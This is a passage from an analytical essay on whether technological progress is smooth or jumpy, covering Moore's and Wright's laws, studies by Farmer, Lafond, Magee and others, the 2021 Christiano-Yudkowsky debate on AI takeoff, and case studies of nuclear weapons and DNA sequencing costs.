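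In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, proposed that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year. The pace later slowed to a doubling every 18 months and then every two years, according to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, so even the most famous steady trend in technology saw its slope halve. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year:

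cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, B is the initial cost and m is the rate of decline. If m is 0.10, cost falls by a little under 10 per cent a year.

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost depends on how many units people have made so far:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production and w is a constant. If w is 0.5, cost falls by 29 per cent every time cumulative production doubles. People often attribute the law to learning by doing.

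Moore's law describes cost as falling at a steady rate over time, however much is produced. Under Wright's law, cost falls as cumulative production grows, so if a government suddenly ordered ten times as many aircraft, they should soon become cheaper. That drop would look like a jump on a plot of cost against time, but would lie on a smooth curve on a plot of cost against cumulative production.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two laws and four rival formulas on 62 technologies. For each technology, they had 10 to 39 years of data on annual production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. They tested the formulas by *hindcasting*, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to a past year, forecasting the later costs and measuring the errors. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

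Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. One formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. The technology being forecast mattered much more than the law used, because the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws.

The two laws performed so similarly because production in almost every series grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, cost falls at the rate w × g under Wright's law, which is the same as Moore's law with m = w × g. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size.

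Telling the laws apart requires cases in which production changed abruptly, such as military production during the Second World War. François Lafond and colleagues studied this case in 2020 and found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If that holds more widely, a rush of production speeds up progress, but by less than Wright's law alone would imply.

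### How large an ordinary surprise is

Both laws describe an average path. To judge whether an advance is a jump, we also need to know how far costs usually deviate from that path. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated these deviations for 53 technologies. They started with 66 but dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically reliable decline, including crude oil, nuclear electricity and American corn.

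They modelled the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + surprise

The drift is the technology's average yearly change. The surprise is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) differs between technologies. In a random walk, the gain from an unusually good year is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the new cost and assumes the old rate of progress. With a fitted trend line, we would expect the cost to return to the line.

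Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, using only six years of data for each forecast. In 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, the errors grew with time about as fast as the model implied. To get this match, they had to change the model so that about 63 per cent of each year's surprise recurred in the following year's change. Unusually fast years therefore tend to come in succession. They found little evidence that extreme surprises were more common than under a bell curve.

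Technologies that improve faster also have larger surprises. On average, the typical surprise was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline, so a technology with a rate of 0.10 has a typical surprise of just under 0.10, or about one year of progress. The table shows some cases. Its last column gives the size of a jump of ten years' progress in one year, as a multiple of the typical surprise. The last two columns were calculated by dividing Farmer and Lafond's rounded estimates, so they are rough for the slow technologies.

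| Technology | Yearly decline in log cost | Typical surprise | Typical surprise in years of progress | Ten-year jump, in typical surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 21 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Electric cookers | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 | 5 |
| Aluminium from ore | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 | 2.5 |

For solar modules, a jump of ten years' progress would mean that the price fell by two-thirds in one year instead of by a tenth. On a bell curve, the chance of that is less than one in ten billion a year. A few thousand forecasts are too few to check a bell curve that far out, so the exact figure means little, but such a year clearly wouldn't be ordinary noise. Even a jump of four and a half years' progress would stand out, because it would be three times the size of a typical surprise and should occur by chance about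 once in 700 years.

Aluminium's cost, by contrast, fell so slowly and fluctuated so much that a jump worth ten years of progress should occur by chance about once in 160 years. For a technology like this, a jump of that size is weak evidence of a real break unless it is also robust.

Ordinary deviations from the trend still add up over time. Solar modules had become about 10 per cent cheaper each year for decades, yet the model gave a roughly 5 per cent chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

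The 53 series also contain several clear changes of trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model them separately, but found that they were neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. Forecasts also improved when they used longer histories, up to 16 years, as expected if each technology's rate of improvement is fairly stable. However, they note that studies of computing over long periods found that the percentage gains grew, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of about 50 years or less.

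The sample leaves out most of the events on the AI Impacts list. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and many of the series are only 15 or 20 years long. Most come from the database that Nagy and colleagues used, where a series needed at least ten years of costs for a product whose basic unit stayed the same. A cost series like this starts when people are already making and selling the product, so it can't show the arrival of the first transatlantic cable or the first atomic bomb, which had no earlier version to compare prices with. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about established products but very little about the first appearance of a new technology.

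### Technology domains

Christopher Magee's group at MIT measured performance more directly, for example by the power an engine delivers for each dollar it costs. The group divides technology into *domains*, which are sets of devices that do the same job using the same recognisable body of knowledge. For each domain, the researchers collect only the values that set a new record.

*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) describes the group's main data set as covering 71 measures in 28 domains. The record for piston engines has 22 data points between 1896 and 1971, and an exponential curve with growth of about 7 per cent a year accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in them. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) give annual improvement rates of 3 to 65 per cent across domains.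 They attribute the differences mainly to how strongly a device's parts interact and how its performance changes with size.

Many earlier writers described progress as an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, argue that these curves are short stretches of a noisy exponential trend, and that the levelling off does not last in a whole domain, as opposed to a single company or component. They also used patent citation patterns to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 domains. The estimates range from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 per cent for some network software. Since the method assumes that each domain improves at a steady rate, these estimates can't show whether any domain improved in jumps.

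Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, drew the strongest conclusion from this work, that "no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities in performance". Some management writers had defined a discontinuous innovation as one that improves performance five to ten times, or cuts cost by 30 to 50 per cent, and had listed examples from industries such as cement, glass, airlines and microcomputers. Park and Magee replied that large gains between two data points are to be expected in a fast-moving domain, because researchers may have missed the products in between.

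The objection about missing products is strong for fast domains. At 65 per cent a year, a fivefold improvement takes about three years, so two products launched that far apart could differ fivefold and both be on trend. The objection is weaker for slow domains. At 3 per cent a year, a fivefold improvement takes 54 years, so half a century of gradual gains would have to be missing from the data. Several events on the AI Impacts list, such as the *Great Eastern*, come from slow domains.

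Park and Magee's conclusion is also about what researchers had demonstrated, so it is compatible with jumps having happened. The AI Impacts list does not quite refute it, because the label "robust" is not based on a statistical test. However, Magee's domains are poorly suited to finding jumps between lineages. Each domain covers one body of knowledge, so a replacement that worked on a different principle would normally belong to another domain, with its own curve.

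### Paths that look like steps

Researchers who track individual product specifications have found a different pattern. In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong's summary of the study in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), performance rose in steps, with little improvement between them, rather than following a single S-curve.

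Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this idea into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. It estimates the size of a technology's next improvement and the time until it arrives, and assumes no progress in the meantime. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, monitors, printers and car batteries. For each technology they recorded the best product on sale, such as the monitor with the most pixels per square inch, and tried to predict the last five years of the data, 2005 to 2009.

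In the simplest version of the test, the median error on a logarithmic scale was 0.20 for Step And Wait and 0.45 for a constant growth rate. A forecast of no change had an error of 0.24, so for a typical technology in the sample, assuming that the best product would stay as good for five years was more accurate than extending its past growth. When the researchers added information such as the number of competing technologies, the errors fell to 0.13 for Step And Wait and 0.30 for constant growth.

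Sood and colleagues conclude that Moore's law does not generalise, partly because almost none of their technologies matched its rate of doubling every 18 months. That finding is consistent with Farmer and Lafond's model, in which each technology has its own rate. Forecasts that assumed constant growth were also poor, which is a more serious objection to generalising the law, although they come from one five-year period. The data also leave out what buyers paid, so they would not show progress if a monitor's resolution stayed the same for years while its price kept falling.

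A step in this sense is usually not a jump, because Sood and colleagues count any improvement as a step, however small. For incandescent lamps, the model's average step was a gain of about 12 per cent in light per watt after a wait of about 20 years. Steady progress at the average rate would have produced the same gain over those 20 years, so the jump, measured as progress beyond that rate, is zero.

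M'Hamdi and Jeong looked at far more products, using 1,739,040 records of electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. They chose 29 capabilities for detailed study, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they found the value that only the best 1 per cent of new products exceeded. They defined the frontier as the highest such value up to that year, and counted a substantial advance whenever it had improved by more than a factor of about 1.26 since the last year with enough data.

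They grouped advances in consecutive years into episodes. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8 per cent) lasted a single year. The share stayed between 72 and 83 per cent when they varied the threshold from about 1.12 to 2. They also examined 73 three-year windows, each starting with a substantial advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79.3 per cent of a window's gain.

If progress were perfectly even, the first year of a three-year window would supply a third of the gain. But every window begins with an advance, which raises the first year's share even for a technology that improves fairly steadily. For example, if a capability gains 5 units in an average year and 12 in an unusually good one, and only the good years pass the threshold for an advance, then a window with one good year followed by two average ones gains 22 units, 55 per cent of them in the first year.

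Real frontiers were lumpier than that, but their advances don't seem to be more clustered than chance would make them. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, the frontier advanced substantially in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11 per cent. If every capability had an independent 11 per cent chance of an advance each year, and all advances were the same size, 89 per cent of episodes would last one year and the first year would supply about 89 per cent of the gain in a window. M'Hamdi and Jeong's figures are a little below both. The comparison is rough because their 29 chosen capabilities may have advanced more often than the wider sample.

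M'Hamdi and Jeong's own test of timing points in a similar direction. They compared the real dates of advances with dates shuffled within eight-year blocks, and none of their timing measures differed significantly after they corrected for running several tests. They acknowledge that to show a real pattern of long stability and sudden change, they would need to compare the data with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

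The definition of the frontier also makes progress look more like a staircase. Because the frontier is the highest value so far, it can't fall, and one unusually good year or one catalogue error can flatten it for years. A year needed only 40 products to be included, and in such a small group the top 1 per cent is little more than the single best product. Years without enough data can make several years of gradual progress look like one advance.

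### Why smooth trends and steps can both be real

The datasets differ in what they measure and how closely they look at it.

| Source | Measure | Unit of study | Best or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues; Farmer and Lafond | Cost per unit, yearly | Whole industries | Often a yearly average |
| Magee's group | Performance, often per dollar, at irregular dates over decades | A domain | Record values |
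| Sood and colleagues | One specification, yearly | One technology in one market | Best product on sale |
| M'Hamdi and Jeong | One specification, yearly | One kind of component | Value that the best 1 per cent exceed |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in time resolution. A record changes only when someone launches a better product, so any record shows steps if the data are frequent enough. Magee's piston engine data have one point every three or four years over 75 years, so the steps merge into a noisy exponential.

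Widely spaced data may have exaggerated the jumps in book production, and they can also produce apparent jumps when the underlying rate of progress never changes. Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar modules imply that surprises over a decade would typically add up to about six years of progress. If someone had recorded solar prices only once every ten years, about one ten-year gap in 17 would have contained an apparent jump equal to ten years of progress, even though a jump that large within a single year would be almost impossible.

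Progress looks smoother when many components are combined, because their jumps rarely coincide. If 29 components each had an independent 11 per cent chance of improving by 26 per cent in any year, the standard deviation of one component's yearly progress would be almost three times its mean, but that of the average across all 29 would be only about half the mean. An industry's cost per unit similarly combines the results of many firms, parts and processes, so it can fall fairly steadily even when individual improvements arrive in bursts. The smoothing would be weaker if one shared advance improved many components at once.

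The best and average products also improve differently. In a typical capability that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied, only 1.46 per cent of product records came within 25 per cent of that year's frontier. A much better new component can therefore move the frontier a long way while hardly affecting what most customers buy. A yearly average price would show the change later and more gradually, as buyers switched.

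The size of the steps matters most for forecasts. M'Hamdi and Jeong's threshold, a 1.26-fold improvement, equals only about half a year of progress for a technology that improves as fast as transistors did, and a little over two years for one that improves like solar modules. An advance that just passed the threshold would be a ten-year jump only if the capability had been improving by about 2 per cent a year or less. So the finding that most advances take one year is compatible with Farmer and Lafond's finding that yearly surprises usually equal a year or two of progress.

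The timing of a step is much harder to predict than a technology's rate of improvement over a decade. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to use the past movement of the frontier to forecast which capabilities would advance substantially in a given year. Adding twenty market indicators, including the number of competing manufacturers and the growth in the number of products, made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years.

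## Does heavy investment make progress smoother?

The datasets record how technologies improved but not how much effort went into improving them, so we can't use them to check directly whether investment makes progress smoother. Much of the case that it does rests on an argument about how research works. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended this argument in a series of online conversations in September 2021, mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Rohin Shah, who also took part, later led a Google DeepMind safety paper that gives a short version of the argument.

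### The crowded-field argument

Christiano was fairly confident that when an improvement would obviously be worth a lot, many people look for it. He was more confident that making anything valuable usually takes a lot of work. Together, these claims suggest that the more people have searched an area, the more confident we can be that no small, easy idea will transform it, because one of them would probably have found it already.

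*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) explains that researchers in a crowded field go for the easiest gains first, so a single insight that produces a big jump becomes increasingly hard to find. They also divide the work into many smaller problems. Some of these are substitutes, as when better tyres and a better engine both save a car fuel. Gains on substitutes add up, and because they seldom all arrive together, the total grows more steadily than any one of them. Other problems are complements, where each limits what the others can achieve, so solving one barely improves the whole. For example, a phone with a superb camera sensor still takes blurred pictures if its lens is poor.

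Christiano turned the argument into a prediction about machine learning. He would be surprised if one clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power, and he expected this threshold to fall as the field grew. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Christiano agreed that it had exceeded the threshold in translation, by roughly 100 times for English to German and 10 times for English to French, but he did not expect more wins that big. His claim was therefore that large jumps become less likely as a field grows, which is consistent with one having happened only four years earlier.

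### One large improvement or a hundred small ones

Averaging across research projects smooths progress, as averaging across components does. Suppose instead that a technology improves only when one particular project succeeds. The project has a 10 per cent chance of success each year, and a success adds 1 unit of performance. Progress averages 0.1 units a year, but most years bring none, and about one in ten brings ten years' average progress at once. The standard deviation of a year's progress is 0.3 units, three times the average.

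If a hundred independent projects each have the same 10 per cent chance of success each year, and each success adds 0.01 units, average progress is still 0.1 units a year, but the standard deviation falls to 0.03. Progress is between 0.04 and 0.16 units in about 97 years out of 100. A year with at least twice the average progress comes about once in 500 years, and a year with ten times the average would require all hundred projects to succeed.

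Here too, the smoothing is weaker if one advance, such as faster computers, helps many projects at once. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two projects, the standard deviation rises to about 0.1, as large as the average, and adding more projects hardly reduces it. Shah and colleagues expect progress on substitutes to be at least partly independent, which is enough for some smoothing, but any remaining correlation limits how much.

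The improvements also need to be of similar size. If one of the hundred projects is worth half of the total and the others share the rest, the standard deviation is 0.15, about the same as with four equal projects. A critic of Christiano's view argued that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, so much of the jumpiness remains after averaging. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 conversations, replied that historically the ideas explored, including those in computer science, have not been so unequal that averaging fails when thousands or millions of people contribute. This part of the argument has to rely on evidence, because we can't infer how unequal the ideas are from the number of people searching.

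### When bottlenecks make progress uneven

The crowded-field argument, that solving one bottleneck has little effect, is right when several parts are holding a technology back. If only one part is, solving that bottleneck can improve the whole technology a great deal. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model that covers both situations.

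In the model, a technology consists of components, and its cost is the sum of their costs. Changing one component also affects others that depend on it. The number of components affected, including the one that changes, is *d*. Inventors work by trial and error:

1. They pick a component at random.
2. They draw new random costs for it and for every component that depends on it.
3. They keep the new costs if the group's total has fallen, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

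In the long run, cost falls as a power of the number of attempts, *t*, much as it falls with cumulative production under Wright's law:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ and *d* are both 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If their product is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 per cent, which is typical of real technologies. The total number of components does not affect this long-run rate.

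Progress is slower with more connections because several new costs have to be low together. Suppose each component's cost has fallen to a tenth of its maximum, and a new draw is equally likely to give any cost up to that maximum. Redrawing one component's cost lowers it one time in ten. Redrawing four at once lowers their total only about one time in 940.

In real designs, some components have more connections than others. A component can improve when inventors pick it or another component that affects it, so how fast it improves depends on the smallest group of components it can change with. The slowest components end up accounting for most of the cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs, 50,000 times each. In the first, four components tied for slowest but improved at different moments, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In the second, one component was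 slowest because it could only change as part of a group of four. Costs hardly moved for long periods, then dropped sharply when that component improved. The third design had two slowest components, and its results were in between.

In this model, smoothness depends on the number of critical bottlenecks, which more spending doesn't change. More money pays for more attempts each year, so the same steps happen in less time. This makes jumps smaller when they are measured in years of progress. If inventors make ten times as many attempts a year, a step that would have been worth 30 years of progress is worth only three, even though it cuts the cost by the same percentage. A well-funded technology could therefore stay below the ten-year threshold while improving in steps as large, in percentage terms, as those of a neglected one.

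The model describes good engineers poorly, because they learn from earlier attempts, concentrate on a known bottleneck and sometimes redesign the product to remove it. McNerney and colleagues proposed tests against real designs but did not carry them out, partly because γ is hard to measure. Their result shows that bottlenecks can make progress smoother or more uneven, but not which is more common.

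### Measures that people try to improve

If effort smooths progress, jumps should be rarer in measures that closely track what makers and buyers want than in incidental features. The categories AI Impacts uses for its 38 trends allow a rough test of this.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps per trend | Trends with a jump | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 13 | 11 |
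| Technical feature, such as brightness | 8 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern fits the crowded-field argument. If the trends were independent, a gap as wide as 11 out of 16 against 0 out of 6 would arise by chance about once in 160 times. But many of the product features overlap, so the evidence is weaker than that.

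The count of zero large jumps among performance measures also depends on how the researchers sorted the measures. They must have put the power of explosives in another category, because nuclear weapons jumped ahead there by about 7,000 years of progress. But explosive power for a given weight is close to what a bomb designer wants. Counting it as a performance measure would give one large jump in seven trends.

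A bigger problem is that the kind of measure is only a stand-in for effort. A performance measure usually combines several features, and averaging them would make it smoother even if nobody worked harder on it. Some individual features also attracted plenty of effort. For example, shipping companies competed for decades to have the fastest passenger liner across the Atlantic.

For a few trends, the group's researchers also guessed how much effort people were putting into improving the measure, on a scale from 1 to 5. The guesses cover only 15 of the 88 jumps, all in the speed at which messages, passengers or weapons could cross the Atlantic. The same event can have different scores for different measures, because people may have cared about carrying passengers quickly but not weapons.

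| Guessed effort | Jumps | Robust jumps of 100 years or more | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Columbus's second voyage, 1493, as a carrier of messages |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Long-range aircraft of 1938 and 1945, as carriers of weapons |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | First non-stop flight, 1919; first intercontinental missile, 1957 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866; Concorde, as a carrier of passengers |

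All five of the large robust jumps are in the rows with more effort, the opposite of what the crowded-field argument would suggest. But the researchers scored only jumps, so to find out whether effort makes jumps rarer, we would also need scores for the trends that stayed smooth.

Shah and colleagues cite the AI Impacts search as a check on their argument and describe it as covering measures that people were trying to improve, but that is true of only some of them. The AI Impacts researchers note that nobody was trying in the case of the 1493 crossing, and the Paris Gun's altitude was a by-product of the German army trying to shell a distant city. The search is better evidence that large jumps are uncommon in general than that investment makes them uncommon.

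### The Wright brothers and the edges of a field

In 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first powered flights in an aeroplane, with few serious competitors. Christiano thought this fitted his argument, because the first aeroplanes were worth too little to give many people a reason to work on them. By the time aeroplanes were good enough to matter, a whole industry was improving them. Ajeya Cotra, who was then forecasting AI progress at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained that this view predicts smooth curves only for measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and not for the height someone has flown.

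Yudkowsky replied that such accounts are easy to write afterwards. Earlier machines had not flown, and then one did. He doubted that anyone at the time could have predicted the first flight by looking for profitable industries that led up to it.

A later critic questioned how to define a field. Few people were working on aeroplanes, but rather more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After any surprising success, a defender of the argument could define the field narrowly enough to say it had not been crowded, so no jump would ever count against the argument. One reply was that progress should be jumpier in a narrow field than in a broad one, because a broad field averages over many narrow ones. The critic accepted this but pointed out that the result depends on how we average. The Manhattan Project might look like a small jump in military technology as a whole,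 but the narrow field it belonged to had an outsized effect.

One way to keep the boundary fixed is to choose the measure first and then count everyone working on it, by whatever means. For the speed of crossing the Atlantic, that means counting both ships and aeroplanes. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years before 1919. The Wrights' 1903 machine had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But no aeroplane could fly that far without stopping until 1919. When one did, sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed entered the transatlantic record at once and produced the jump of 351 years.

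In this case, investment in liners did not prevent a jump, because the decisive improvements were in aeroplanes and did not affect the record until aeroplanes had enough range to make the crossing. Observers could have predicted the jump from the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from the progress of liners alone.

The same critic raised a harder problem, that smooth progress may attract the crowd. If a field offers many small improvements that pay well, ordinary researchers can contribute and companies will hire them. If it offers a few very large improvements, only a few people can make progress. In that case, we can infer from a crowd what progress in the field is like now, but the crowd is only weak evidence against a future break. High-temperature superconductors partly fit this worry, because the jump came from ceramics after decades of work concentrated on metal alloys.

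### Secrets and physical facts

Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work but thought that more premises were needed to conclude that progress would be smooth. If an advance will eventually cost $100 billion, expecting smooth progress means assuming that several competitors will spend $10 billion first and that this already buys much of the benefit. The second assumption fails if much of the benefit comes only past a large threshold. The first fails if the advance needs only 20 or 200 people, and Yudkowsky said that core research teams often don't work well with more than about 50. The dispute was partly about how common "secrets" are, the investor Peter Thiel's word for important facts that few people know and that give them an edge.

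Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested looking at Thiel's own record. Thiel had done extremely well as an investor and had backed many start-ups with grand plans for physical technologies. Karnofsky did not think any of them had come close to achieving those plans, although some had made money in less exciting ways. He also did not see how he could give one dramatic leap more than a 5 per cent chance because it sounded plausible when judged on its details, without doing the same for all the start-ups that promise to transform their industries. Examples of small companies beating large ones should be weighed against the failures. If start-up investors earn ordinary returns on average, allowing for the risk, then big undiscovered opportunities are probably not common.

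Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that even a perfectly efficient market can't take undiscovered facts of physics into account. The first atomic bombs took rare materials and a huge industrial effort because of how fission works. If physics had allowed an easier route, one person might have found it in private, much as Andrew Wiles worked quietly for seven years on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Bensinger also imagined someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will one day allow one bomb to destroy a city. That person could learn almost nothing about how powerful the bomb would be from the history of bridges and ships.

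Shah answered that if sudden leaps are rare across many unrelated fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. He compared the problem to guessing whether a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton in her house. Most people don't, so we should think it unlikely unless we learn something relevant, such as that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Similarly, if one in twenty past technologies had made a certain kind of leap, Shah would start at 5 per cent for the next one and adjust as he learned more about it. He agreed that "totally new physics" should raise the estimate a lot.

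Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the conversation, thought history could still be informative when the physics is unfamiliar, because it can show how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often they overestimate the difference between a new technology and the old one. Bensinger replied that neither fact would help much to estimate the bomb's power.

By this point they disagreed less about the general method than about when specific knowledge should override the base rate. The crowded-field argument is about the people searching, so it can give only a starting estimate of what they will find. Shah and colleagues allow for this, accepting that a large enough paradigm change could create a new set of problems with a very different rate of progress. Whether AI resembles the bomb in this respect is a separate dispute.

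### Steady effort and sudden effort

The argument for smoothness assumes that effort has been high for years. A sudden rise in effort has a very different effect, which we can calculate from a power law like McNerney's. Suppose cost falls by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total effort, and people have put in one unit of effort a year for 30 years. One more year at that level cuts the cost by about 1 per cent. If they had put in ten units every year, the cut would be the same, because total effort would again grow by a thirtieth.

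But if effort suddenly rises from one unit to ten, the cost falls by 9 per cent that year, as much as it would have fallen in ten years at the old level, which is a jump of nine years. Cost then falls by about 7 per cent in the next year and by 2.4 per cent ten years later, so progress is faster after the jump, but this effect slowly wears off. In this calculation, growth in investment changes the percentage rate of progress, while a high but constant level does not.

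For this reason, Shah and colleagues define continuity relative to inputs. They expect general AI abilities to improve fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase, but they make no claim about whether progress will be smooth over time. If AI systems begin to do AI research, effort could grow so fast that progress looks like a jump when plotted against time, and their assumption would still hold.

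Large spending today does limit sudden rises in a simpler way, because a big budget is harder to multiply than a small one. When the largest AI projects cost around $100 million, one participant in an online discussion imagined a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that had already been running for five years. It would have cost about $1 trillion, or ten thousand times as much. But the computing power used in the largest AI projects was growing so fast at the time that even this much spending would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead.

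## Heavily funded technologies that sped up sharply

The Manhattan Project is hard to reconcile with the view that heavy funding makes progress smooth. It was one of the most expensive research programmes up to that time, and it produced a jump equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress in DNA sequencing, magnetic disks, computing and the mathematics of matrix multiplication has also sped up abruptly. How much these cases count against the smooth view depends on how fast each technology was improving before and after, and on whether effort had been high for years or had only recently increased.

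### Nuclear weapons

The figure of about 7,000 years comes from AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which assumes that the power of explosives for their weight had grown exponentially since gunpowder. The bomb is still more than 3,000 years ahead if the trend is a straight line, or an exponential curve that leaves gunpowder out. The comparison slightly understates the bomb's lead, because it uses the whole weight of Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but only the weight of the explosive itself for TNT and the other explosives.

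The result barely depends on how well the bomb worked. If Fat Man had been a hundred times weaker, it would still have been about 45 times as powerful as TNT for its weight and about 2,800 years ahead on the same curve.

An army mostly cares how much destruction it can buy, and AI Impacts notes that some plausible theories predict smooth progress much more strongly in cost than in power per kilogram. The evidence on cost is thin. Just before take-off for Nagasaki, the pilot told an admiral that the bomb cost about $25 million. That is about $335 million in 2014 dollars, or $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. In 1920, TNT cost the equivalent of about $10,500 a ton, and enough ammonium nitrate to do the same work cost about $5,600. If we spread the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests, they cost about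 $111,000 for each ton of TNT they could replace.

The first nuclear weapons cost between 1.6 and 11 times as much as TNT for the same energy. The true gap was probably smaller, since the 1920 TNT prices are for loose explosive and leave out the rest of the bomb. Either way, there is no sign of a jump in cost-effectiveness. Nuclear weapons later became cheaper. AI Impacts estimates very roughly that a 2013 American plan for 3,000 weapons came to $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, about a twenty-fifth of the 1920 price of TNT, but there are too few prices in between to tell how smoothly the cost fell.

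Besides the new physics and the sudden spending, Grace lists two factors that might explain the bomb's jump in power. Physicists understood late that a bomb was possible, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material (the critical mass). AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump mainly to the gap between nuclear and chemical energy, which would have been just as wide without a critical mass.

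The late discovery of fission also seems important. German chemists discovered it in December 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. By the time anyone knew a bomb was possible, it was already worth building at enormous expense, so there was never a period when a few enthusiasts built weak, unprofitable atomic bombs, as the Wrights and their rivals had built weak aeroplanes.

Money can explain the date of the jump in explosive power much better than its size, which is too large to put down to spending under any reasonable allowance. About 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget of more than $20 billion went on building factories and producing the fissile material. A tenth of the budget would probably have produced no bomb, so the project is an example of the large threshold that Yudkowsky worried about. To see how little spending explains the size, suppose that chemical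 explosives had gained a quarter in power for every doubling of total effort, which matches the typical 20 per cent fall in cost. Going from twice the power of TNT to 4,500 times would then have taken about 35 doublings, or 25 billion times as much effort, and chemists would have reached the limits of chemical bonds long before that.

### DNA sequencing

For decades, laboratories read DNA with a method that the biochemist Frederick Sanger published in 1977. It makes partial copies of a stretch of DNA that end at different points, then sorts them by length to work out the order of the chemical letters, or bases. Machines in the early 2000s sorted the copies in thin glass tubes. The methods that replaced Sanger's, mostly forms of sequencing by synthesis, fix a huge number of short fragments to a surface and copy them all at once, while a camera records which base joins each copy at each step.

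The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what its sequencing centres spend per genome. The cost fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007, the last point for the Sanger method, a decline of about 35 per cent a year. Figures for the new machines begin in January 2008, at about $3 million. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the series, lists around $750,000 for that October.

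At the old rate, the fall from $7 million to $750,000 would have taken just over five years, but it took at most one. The jump therefore equals a little over four years of progress at that rate, well short of the ten that AI Impacts requires.

The slope change was bigger. Costs fell by about 80 per cent a year, to less than $8,000 per genome by the start of 2012, which gives a slope ratio of about 3.8. Sequencing was then about 12 years ahead of the Sanger trend. After that, costs fell more slowly than before the switch, by around 23 per cent a year, to about $500 per genome in 2022. The lead over the Sanger trend shrank to about eight years.

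According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures cover labour, chemicals, machines and their software, but not the development of better technology or most of the later analysis. The new machines read shorter pieces, 75 to 150 bases at a time in the most common kinds against 500 to 600 for Sanger machines, so a centre had to read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six to assemble it reliably. The cost per genome includes this extra reading, but the institute's graph of the cost per million bases does not, so the switch from Sanger machines to short-read ones looks five times as large on that graph. The figures since 2008 are also for sequencing with a finished human genome as a guide, which is easier than sequencing the first one.

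The timing of the bend partly reflects when the centres changed machines. Companies had begun selling the new sequencers in 2005 and 2006, when the machines were less developed. If the institute had recorded the cheapest available method at every date, the curve might have bent earlier and less sharply.

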